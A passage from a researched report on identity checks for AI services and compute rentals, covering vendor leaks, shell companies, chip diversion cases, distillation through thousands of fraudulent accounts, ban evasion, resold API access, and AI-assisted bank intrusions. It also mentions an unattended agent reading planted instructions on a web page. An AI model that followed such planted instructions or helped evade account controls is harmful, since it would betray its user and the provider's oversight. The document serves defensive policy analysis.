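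The researchers obtained 2,456 files. Harris, Persona's director of security, says that the test site had no customer data and that the code contained no passwords or keys. The researchers' verified findings cover code and public server records, but no customer documents, so the available evidence indicates that nobody's passport leaked. Harris conceded that Persona had no clear rule about source maps on test sites and no automatic scan to find them, both of which a company that stores passports should have had.

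In the code, the researchers counted 269 kinds of check that Persona's products could perform, including a comparison of selfies with pictures of politicians. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) later reported Persona's reply that no client uses all of them. This is plausible because all of Persona's clients share one set of front-end code, but that also means the code can't show which checks OpenAI uses.

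#### OpenAI's watchlist service

The researchers also pointed to a separate Persona service with "openai-watchlistdb" in its address. Public records of security certificates show that it had existed since November 2023, about a year and a half before OpenAI began asking API organisations for identification. Song told vmfunc that the service compares a person's name, date of birth and country with public sanctions lists, and that it does not use faces or store anything. Song also denied that Persona sends any data it processes for OpenAI to the American or Canadian financial intelligence agencies. Song gave these specific answers knowing that vmfunc would publish them, but vmfunc could not verify them from outside.

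Song volunteered that over 99% of the matches Persona's clients get from lists of politicians and sanctioned people are false. Twenty entries on the sanctions lists cause more than 40% of the false matches. A person who shares a name and birth date with one of those 20 will presumably have trouble with one company after another. A little more data can help an honest customer in this case, since a photograph would often show at once that they aren't the person listed. Persona sells this check as an option, but OpenAI doesn't use it.

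The first report also harmed people by publishing the names of Persona employees that appeared in comments in the code. Strangers threatened the employees, some of whom were interns and recent graduates, and vmfunc removed the names. The names were all already public, but collecting them on one page next to an accusation put the employees at risk.

### The identity documents sent to Discord

The leak at Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, involved identity documents. Discord reported in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the leak might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government documents. The intruder, who wanted to extort a ransom from Discord, also accessed names, email addresses, IP addresses, messages to customer support and the last four digits of some payment cards.

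The number of exposed IDs is in dispute. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reported that the hackers claimed to have more than two million photographs of documents. The hackers had an obvious reason to exaggerate and Discord to prefer a low figure, but Discord's count at least comes from the company that had to notify each victim.

It is also unclear where the intruder got in. Discord blamed 5CA, a company it used for customer support. According to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025), 5CA replied that nobody had compromised its systems, while the hackers said they had used a support agent's account. Both claims could be true, since a stolen login may work without any fault in the system.

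Persona had no part in this leak. Fortune (2026) reported that Discord later tested Persona's age checks on a small number of users and could store their information for up to seven days. Discord ended that test after the February report on Persona's code.

5CA's staff had used the photographs to review appeals from users who disagreed with a decision about their age, and those users were the ones harmed. This complicates the previous section's argument that a person should be able to overrule the software. A human reviewer has to see the document, and at Discord the documents ended up accessible from a customer support system.

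Anthropic's arrangement is safer on this point if its staff follow it by viewing the images in Persona's platform and not copying them into support messages. Customers can still put a copy there themselves by attaching a passport to a help request, and an appeal form that accepts attachments makes this more likely. Persona asks people not to send copies of their identity documents when they contact it about privacy, and OpenAI warns customers not to type full identity documents into its help search.

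### A name joined to a record of questions

When a bank verifies a customer, it connects a name to a list of payments. An AI company that verifies its customers can connect their names to their requests, which may include drafts, medical worries, unpublished research and half-formed business plans.

Persona's file contains Maria's name and a reference for her check. The AI company's account file needs some such reference to show that the account is verified, and it also contains the account number. If the usage records include that number too, anyone with access to all three records can get from a customer's passport to their questions in two steps. The verification file then serves as a small register, and the account number serves as a linking number inside the company. The usage record resembles a log, except that it also contains the content of the exchange. OpenAI states that its logs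 for monitoring API abuse may include customers' prompts and the model's responses.

A thief who stole only the verification file would learn who uses the service and could try to impersonate them. A thief who stole only the usage records would have text listed under account numbers, but the text itself can reveal who wrote it. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches, though it took some work and they needed her to confirm it. If AOL had also released a file matching the numbers to verified names, anyone could have looked up every user.

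Linked records can also identify the wrong person. If one of Maria's colleagues uses the start-up's API key to ask how to break into a bank's network, the records lead to Maria. An investigator who doesn't ask the firm who sent the request may suspect her.

People who fear the records that identity checks leave may avoid asking an AI model legitimate questions. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by 20% or more after the revelations about US surveillance in June 2013. Other things may have contributed to the fall, and reading an encyclopedia is different from using an AI model. But a security researcher whose logs might be misread, or a journalist whose government might demand the records, has more to lose than most readers of Wikipedia.

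For many paying customers, the identity check adds less to a company's records than its critics suggest. OpenAI already collects a name, date of birth, payment details and internet address from paying customers. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts, in a child abuse investigation, and that warrant didn't depend on a passport check. The check makes more difference to people who had used a pseudonym or a prepaid card. It also adds a document number and facial data to everyone's record, and customers can't replace their faces after a leak.

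### The case for keeping the records

A company that deletes all the data from an identity check as soon as the check is over can't leak that data, but it also can't correct its mistakes. Suppose a thief opens an account with a stolen passport and uses the account for fraud, and months later the police visit the passport's owner. If the provider has kept the selfie from the check, it can show that the face belongs to somebody else, or at least that the match was poor. If it has kept only the owner's name and the word "verified", its record wrongly identifies the owner as the account holder and contains no evidence that could clear them.

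Reviewers need evidence to decide appeals, too. A reviewer who can see the original picture may notice that glare covered the expiry date, and can pass the customer without asking for anything new. If nothing is on file, the customer has to send the same passport again. Providers also need to keep some old cases to find out whether their software fails certain groups more often than others.

Misuse of a model can unfold slowly, and investigating it takes time. If a provider deletes its records after 30 days and learns of an attack after four months, it may be unable to identify the account holder. OpenAI may keep data for longer when it bans an account, to protect against further abuse. This makes sense because a provider needs earlier data to recognise a banned customer who returns. However, OpenAI may also end up keeping data longest on people it bans by mistake.

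These reasons justify keeping some records for some time, but not keeping every picture for three years. The number of people at risk in a leak grows with the retention period. A provider that verifies a million people a year has pictures of about a million people on file at any moment if it deletes them after a year, about 247,000 if it deletes them after 90 days, and about 82,000 if it deletes them after 30 days. Most customers who want to appeal will presumably do so within the first few weeks.

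The provider could therefore delete most pictures after about 90 days and keep them longer only where there is an open appeal, a ban or a suspicion of fraud. If a passport theft came to light after the deletion, the provider would no longer have the selfie that could clear the passport's owner. For that reason, a provider might reasonably keep pictures longer for the few customers who get access to dangerous security tools than for those who want help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

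To recognise returning customers, the provider could keep a hash of the document number instead of the picture. An ordinary hash would give little protection, because a thief can compute the hash of every possible number and look for a match. Korean resident numbers issued before October 2020, for example, allow about 36,500 birth dates in a century, two sexes and about 100,000 endings once the check digit is fixed. That makes about 7.3 billion possible numbers, and one good graphics card can hash billions a second. To prevent this attack, the provider would have to include a secret key in the calculation and store the key separately from the hashes. The section "Digital credentials and other ways to verify with less data" covers methods that require the provider to store less.

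## Finding the company behind a compute rental

A customer that rents thousands of chips is nearly always a company, so comparing a face with a passport photograph can identify only the employee who opens the account. The passport doesn't show who owns the company, where its parent is based or whose models the chips will train. Morrison Foerster describes the US rule of November 2026 as covering computing power provided "to or for" companies headquartered in the restricted countries, so the rule can apply even to a customer with reputable local owners if it is working for one of those companies.

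*Global Shell Games*, a book by Findley, Nielson and Sharman about untraceable companies, describes a case in which a director's passport would have revealed almost nothing. In December 2009 Thai special forces in Bangkok seized a cargo plane carrying 35 tons of weapons from North Korea to Iran. The company that had hired the plane had only one director, a 28-year-old woman in New Zealand who had worked as a cook at a Burger King. A firm that set up companies for clients paid her $15 for each document she signed, and had made her a director of scores of other companies. She apparently knew nothing about the weapons. When the book came out, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment.

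Her passport would have passed every test in the previous sections. It was presumably genuine, the photo was of her, and she was authorised to sign for the company.

### The steps of business verification

A provider usually starts with the company register of the country where the customer was formed. The entry shows that the company exists, how old it is and who its directors are. The provider then checks whether the person signing the contract is authorised to sign it. In Sweden, the register records who can sign for a company and whether two people have to sign together. An identity document then shows that the signatory is the person on the register.

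Finding the beneficial owners is harder, because companies can own other companies. A US rule that took effect in 2018 required banks to identify each person who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer, and one person who controlled it. If five people own 20% each, none reaches the threshold. Multiplying shares along a chain of companies can also miss the person in control. Suppose a person owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second company, which owns 51% of a third, which owns 51% of the customer. Multiplying the shares gives the person only about 7% of the customer (0.51^4 ≈ 0.068), but the person can outvote everyone else at each step and so controls the customer. A provider looking for the ultimate parent therefore has to trace voting control up the chain.

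The provider also compares the names it has found with official lists. Kurland (2024), in testimony to the US Senate on export enforcement, described two of them. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on the Entity List. The Unverified List contains companies whose legitimacy officials couldn't confirm when checking how goods were being used. A company formed last month will be on neither list. US financial sanctions also apply to any company that sanctioned persons own at least half of, even if its own name isn't listed, so the provider has to know who owns a company to screen it properly.

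Finally, the provider can ask where the money comes from. Renting 2,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs about $35 million a year. If a company with three employees and no sales signs a contract of that size, someone else is paying and may well be the real user.

| Question | Evidence from a personal document | Evidence from a company register | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company exist? | None | Name, number and date of registration | It may have no business of its own |
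| May this person sign for it? | Who the person is | Directors and, in some countries, signatories | The director may be following a stranger's instructions |
| Who owns it? | Who each declared owner is | Shareholders and sometimes beneficial owners | The real owner may be undeclared |
| Is it on a restricted list? | Names and birth dates to screen | Company names and addresses to screen | The company may be too new to be listed |
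| Where does its money come from? | None | Accounts, if the company has to file them | The accounts may not name the lenders |
| For whom does it work? | None | None | The provider depends on contracts and the customer's word |

### Asking for an untraceable company

Governments agreed long ago that companies shouldn't be able to hide their owners. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to trace a shell company, which has no real business of its own, to the people who control it. The firms that form and sell companies are supposed to do much of this work by asking their clients for identification. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms ask for it.

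The researchers invented 21 consultants and gave each one the most common male name in his supposed home country. In 2010 and 2011, they posed as these men and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries. Each consultant said he wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked which identity documents he would need to provide. The researchers randomly varied the consultants' nationalities and some of the wording to compare how firms treated safe-looking and suspicious clients.

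Three of the researchers repeated the exercise with other colleagues in 2020 and 2021, using about 5,400 emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compared the two rounds in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* Their published percentages don't add up to exactly 100.

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for a certified identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
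| Asked for an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identity document | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of the firms that replied didn't ask for any identification, and about half of the replies included no request for a certified photo document. If each email had an independent 8.7% chance of reaching a firm that wanted no identification, a client who wrote to 30 firms would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one. The average firm's diligence matters little to a client who can shop around for a lax one, just as the average passport office's diligence matters little to an applicant who can choose the weakest.

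Firms in offshore centres were the least likely to sell a company without identification, despite their poor reputation. On average, a client would have had to approach more than 25 of them to find one that asked for nothing, compared with 12 firms in developing countries and around 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. American firms rarely answered, but of the 660 that did, 274 were prepared to sell a company without identification, 324 refused the business and only 62 asked for any document. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a related study of 176 countries, also found that firms in tax havens complied more often, and that mentioning international law affected firms' behaviour.

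Firms weren't much more careful with suspicious clients. When a consultant claimed to work in government procurement in a country known for corruption, fewer firms answered, but compliance also fell. Findley and colleagues suspect this was because the careful firms didn't answer. Offering to pay extra also lowered compliance. But hints of terrorism made firms less likely to offer a company without identification, and so did falsely telling American firms that the tax authority enforced the rule.

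#### What the experiment can't settle

The researchers recorded what firms asked for by email, and some firms might have asked for more before completing a sale. Nobody knows how many of the firms that didn't reply had recognised a dubious client and how many never answer strangers. The two rounds also used different pools of firms, so the rise from 8.7% to 10% is too small to show that things got worse. But it is hard to argue that they got better, even though governments tightened their laws during the decade.

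Stricter laws seem to have had some effect. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found that countries with stricter rules on paper in 2010 also had more compliant firms. They call the relationship relatively strong, but "modest" might be a better word, since its r² of 0.17 means that the rules statistically accounted for about a sixth of the differences between countries. Sharman's summary of the first round, *Global Shell Games* (2014), reports almost no correspondence between firms' behaviour and the FATF's ratings of their countries, so a provider would have been mistaken to trust a customer because its home country had a good rating.

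Most shell companies are legitimate. Businesses use them to hold shares, limit liability or run joint ventures, and honest owners may want privacy from competitors. A small house in Cheyenne, Wyoming, was once the official address of 2,000 companies. A provider that turned away every customer with a shared address or a holding company would lose many legitimate customers.

### Registers of owners

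One remedy is to make companies declare their beneficial owners to a government register. Britain did this and made the register public, but it didn't ask companies to prove what they declared. Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr XXXXXX and for a Mr Jesus Christ, listed as resident in Heaven.

Britain began requiring directors and registered owners to verify their identities in November 2025, and gave existing ones about a year to do it. This should eventually keep invented names such as Mr Christ off the register. But a stand-in with a valid passport, such as the cook in Auckland, would pass. Verification shows that the declared owner is a real person, but the register still depends on the company to declare the right one. False declarations are a crime, but somebody has to investigate for the law to help.

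Company ownership records have become harder to access in the European Union. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that gave the general public access to national ownership registers, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Banks kept their access because money-laundering law requires them to check customers. A compute provider has no such duty under that law and would probably have to show a legitimate interest separately in each country.

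The United States has largely given up its register of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, and reporting began in 2024. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It also said it would delete the information US persons had already submitted. Randall (2026) reports in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* that 99.9% of companies are now exempt.

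The remaining duty to report owners covers only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. A company formed in Delaware is therefore exempt even if all its owners live in Shanghai. That seems backwards if the aim is to find foreign owners, because they can avoid the duty by forming an American company.

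Compute providers lose little immediately because they never had access to the database, which was open only to authorities and, with the customer's consent, to banks. But a provider that reports a suspicious American customer to the government can no longer expect investigators to have the customer's owners on file.

### Cases involving restricted chips

Courts have confirmed some cases of chips going to China through other companies. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that its Operation Gatekeeper investigation had led to guilty pleas from a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner. They admitted smuggling and unlawful exports in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Because the company was American, a seller that checked only the buyer's country would have seen nothing wrong. A law firm's article on Mondaq therefore advises sellers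 to identify the end user even when dealing with a US company.

Other cases are still only accusations. The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants charged in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The investigation began with an anonymous tip. Fortune (2025) reported that the servers went from the United States to Singapore and then Malaysia, and that the Singaporean government didn't know where they had ended up. Local media connected the case with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. An earlier Fortune article (2025) reported that the minister responsible did not make that connection because the investigation was still going on.

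#### Megaspeed

The largest unresolved case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power. It started in 2015 as 7Road International, part of a Chinese gaming business, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped move restricted chips to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia was known to face charges as of 11 November 2026.

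Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, found in Singapore's company register that Swiftdata owned all of Megaspeed's shares and that both companies had the same sole director. When Liang visited Swiftdata's registered address, an interior design firm was using it. The firm's co-founder said that it had been there for more than four years and that he had never heard of Swiftdata. The design firm and Swiftdata had the same company secretary, which may innocently explain the shared address.

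Megaspeed's accounts show that its total assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, while its liabilities grew from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion. Nearly all of the new money must therefore have come from lenders, suppliers or customers paying in advance, rather than its owner. Thairath Online, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, states that Megaspeed never explained how it paid for the chips. Megaspeed's auditors gave the accounts the best possible opinion, but that opinion covers whether the accounts are fairly presented, not who uses the chips.

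The records of Megaspeed's affiliates abroad are odd too. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed's links to rural Australian store raise fresh questions in Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report, describes filings in Delaware and Australia that name a 29-year-old man as sole officer. He gave his home address as a newsagent's shop in a country town north of Melbourne. His mother, who ran the shop, told Reuters that he lived in Shanghai and had no connection to the company in Singapore. The Australian affiliate's business address was a virtual office in Sydney. None of this is illegal in itself, and Reuters couldn't reach the man.

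It isn't clear who ran Megaspeed. According to Liang, one executive was a director only from March to November 2023. But the Department of Justice identifies her as the chief executive whom US agents interviewed in June 2025, and Reuters describes her as a controlling shareholder. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief lawyer told a White House official she was "not as important" in the company as she made out. At least one of these descriptions must be incomplete, and checking the directors' passports would not have shown who was in charge.

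The allegation of diversion rests mainly on missing hardware. Tom's Hardware reported that US officials had noticed a gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of its known data centres. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg later found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips Megaspeed bought through other manufacturers by 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed hardware. According to trade records from Malaysia, Megaspeed was still importing Nvidia hardware in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and brought in 17,544 or more GB300 chips that month. Server makers and intermediaries also sell Nvidia's chips, so Megaspeed could have obtained them even if Nvidia had stopped its own sales.

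Politicians have claimed more than the public evidence shows. Senator Cotton's office (2025) published a letter that describes the Megaspeed case as diversion to China through "a network of shell companies and subsidiaries". *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) reports that corporate records connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment, but that alone wouldn't prove that the Chinese state controls the company now. The US Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

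Megaspeed denies the claims against it. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which the company said that US officials, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it within six months and found no violations. Nvidia has called the claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". But the Justice Department confirmed in November 2026 that its criminal investigation was continuing.

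### Resale of computing power

A restricted company can get computing power without possessing the chips. In August 2024, Reuters found public tender documents in which at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University, for example, paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. It bought the service through a Chinese intermediary, so the university was not Amazon's direct customer.

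The amount of computing power can be much larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecommunications company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, intended for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. At roughly 36,000 units of total processing performance each, together they would have about seven times the threshold in the 2026 rule.

As far as anyone has shown, these rentals were legal at the time, but they show that a provider can correctly verify its direct customer and still not know who will use the compute. The intermediary in China and the telecommunications company in Indonesia were real, registered businesses. To find the user, the provider would have had to ask each of them whom it was buying for.

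Resale is also an ordinary business. Small companies often rent from a reseller for its support, local billing or better prices. A reseller may not want to show its customer list to a supplier that could take those customers away. A provider can reasonably exempt small resales and require a reseller to name any customer above a certain size. The provider could also have an outside auditor examine the list, so that its own sales staff never see it.

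### What the provider can see for itself

Rented chips stay in the data centre, so a provider would hardly face the question of where the hardware went, as in the Megaspeed case. The provider can also learn things about the customer that no document shows.

The provider can compare the chip-hours it bills with the customer's description of its business. A company that says it runs a small translation service but keeps 4,000 chips busy for three months is either lying or renting far more computing than it needs. However, the bills don't show who benefits from the computing, and two honest companies can need very different amounts.

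The provider can see which bank account the money comes from. If an unrelated company in another country pays a Singaporean customer's bills, the provider should ask why. There may be a good reason. For example, an investor may pay the customer's suppliers directly.

The provider can ask to see the agreement under which its customer will use or resell the computing power. It can also reserve the right to inspect records and to end the contract if the customer has lied about its owners. The provider should negotiate these terms at the start, because they are most useful before it begins to count on the customer's revenue.

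**Network location.** The provider can log the internet addresses from which people control the machines. If they are all in one city in China, the provider has reason to question a customer that claims to work only for Malaysian hospitals. An address elsewhere is much weaker evidence, because people can hide their location. The researchers who wrote to company-formation firms were in the United States, and used proxy servers to make their emails seem to come from other countries.

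No single provider can see all the computing power a customer uses. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. Providers could use it to learn that a customer close to a reporting threshold was also renting heavily elsewhere. But if the same owner uses a different company with each provider, the lists have no entry in common. The technique would work better on lists of beneficial owners than on lists of company names, but providers would first have to identify those owners.

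Heim and Egan also wanted the government to collect regional figures on smaller customers every six months. A sudden increase in one region might reveal that someone was splitting a large project among several customers, even if each looked unremarkable.

### Large customers and small accounts

The strongest reason for optimism is that large compute customers are few and stay for a long time. At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s, about the threshold in the 2026 rule, bring in around $13.3 million a year. For $50,000, less than 0.4% of the first year's revenue, a provider could hire a lawyer in the customer's home country and visit its offices. The same share of a $20 monthly subscription is 90 cents a year, which is too little to investigate anyone, so providers check small accounts with a photograph of an identity document and a selfie.

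Providers also have more time for checks when a company rents compute. A provider identifying an individual decides in minutes, but a large rental takes weeks to negotiate and then runs for months or years. If the customer's use, payments or owners change, the provider can ask for identification again.

Megaspeed is an awkward case for this argument. It was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia, according to Bloomberg, and it had audited accounts, a handful of landlords and a supplier that could have asked questions. US investigators have been looking at it for about two years, with powers that no provider has, and the public still doesn't know who its customers were. But the investigators did notice it because of its size, and an equally opaque company renting eight chips would probably never have attracted attention.

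The provider also has a financial reason not to check its largest customers too carefully. Losing a customer that rents a third of its chips might bankrupt it, and the salespeople who know that customer best may earn a commission on the contract. The provider can reduce this conflict by having staff whose pay doesn't depend on sales decide whether to approve the customer. The conflict is harder to remove when the whole company depends on one customer, and then a regulator or an independent auditor would have to do the check.

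## API accounts after the holder has been verified

Now that Maria has passed the check, her start-up's account counts as verified. The provider's software identifies the account's requests by its API key, so the provider knows who opened the account but needs another way to find out who is using it.

### How someone else ends up using the account

Most account sharing is harmless. The start-up's nine employees may all use one key, and a developer who failed OpenAI's check reported online that their spouse had joined the account and passed instead. But *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes Chinese AI companies that bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

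Some account holders resell access to strangers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Claude account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. A passport check would have identified at most the reseller.

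Some users don't know whose model they are using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's.

A thief who steals an API key can use a verified account without passing an identity check. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who looked up the account's owner would have found a victim of the theft rather than the attackers.

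Criminals can also pay a stranger to open an account and pass the check with the stranger's own face and passport. Banks call people who lend out their accounts money mules. British banks have to identify every customer, but the fraud prevention service Cifas recorded more than 37,000 accounts in 2023 that showed signs of such use. Employers have a similar problem with remote staff. American employers must examine identity documents from everyone they hire, but CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) describes North Korean workers who used fraud to seek jobs at technology companies, with their pay going to the regime.

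Finally, Maria may give the key to a software agent that runs unattended overnight. She is still the verified customer, but knowing her identity does little to predict what the agent will do, especially if it reads a web page where somebody has planted instructions for it. Asking for another selfie would confirm that Maria was present, but it wouldn't make the agent's behavior easier to predict.

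### Fraudulent accounts and distillation

The largest known networks of false accounts belonged to people who wanted to copy a model through distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training a weaker model to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic prohibits others from doing it to Claude without permission and doesn't sell Claude in China.

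In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba. Lawfare gives Anthropic's figures as more than 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had named seven companies.

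| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
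| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The other two companies that Anthropic named in September were SenseTime, which bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax, which ran a resale service through a shell company. Anthropic gave no totals for either.

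These figures come from a competitor of the accused companies, and outsiders can't check them. The three US agencies support the general accusation, but their list of six companies includes StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the agencies' allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

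#### The signals that exposed them

The accounts in the February disclosure averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic found accounts that stood out because they shared payment methods, sent requests in identical patterns and coordinated their timing. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

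The operators tried to avoid detection. One resale network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. But a large operation is hard to hide completely. On its peak day, Alibaba's network made nearly 3 million exchanges from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest.

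None of these signals depends on the customer's name, so a company could have found the same patterns if every account holder had been correctly identified.

#### Whether the accounts had passed an identity check

Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it had asked the holders of any of these accounts for identity documents. In February it wrote that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories that people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited most, but it didn't say whether this included asking for documents.

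Most of the February accounts had probably never faced a document check. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was asking for identification only in "a small number of cases", where it saw signs of fraud or abuse. The company has not said what share of users will face the check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

The later campaigns are harder to judge because Anthropic writes that resale services opened accounts with "false identities", which could mean forged passports or invented names. It describes Alibaba's first pool more precisely, as accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, neither of which requires a passport. The campaigns therefore show that a provider can't rely on email addresses and payment cards, but leave open how well document checks would have worked.

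### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean financial firms and stole customers' data. CrowdStrike, an American security company, identified servers connected with the campaign (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000 (Coker, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, 2026).

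The attacker mainly used ARTEX, a free, open-source program from China that uses AI to look for ways into a network. ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked Claude where to find Telegram groups that trade in stolen Korean data. It isn't clear how much of this work Anthropic's models did, because Claude Code can run on other companies' models, and some of the attacker's sessions used models from Zhipu and xAI.

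CrowdStrike found a suspect without needing any AI company's customer records. The attacker had left server folders containing Claude Code session histories open to anyone on the internet. In one session, the user had asked for help with a CV for a security researcher job. The CV gave an age of 26 and a university in Guangdong, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

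CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker, but it can't confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). It has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. On 8 October, the police were still trying to find out whether they were looking for one person or a group (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

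*Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) argues that a register of AI users' identities would have done no better, because the attacker wasn't hiding behind an anonymous account. ID checks at Anthropic would indeed have had no effect on ARTEX or the DeepSeek model. But a verified Claude account could have helped confirm or rule out the person in the CV, if the attacker had opened it himself.

Investigators also can't count on attackers being this careless. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes another campaign, against government and financial systems in four countries, which researchers discovered in June 2026 through another open folder. Careful attackers are less likely to appear in reports, so two such cases in one year are weak evidence that attackers are often careless.

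### Keeping banned users out

In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using subscriptions registered under new identities. Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first.

A limit of one verified account per person, such as OpenAI's, should slow this down. At £100 per person, replacing Alibaba's first pool of accounts would cost about £500,000. Alibaba could afford that, but it would also have to find nearly 5,000 people in supported countries and rely on them to keep quiet. A lone fraudster who has to find a new person after each ban may well give up.

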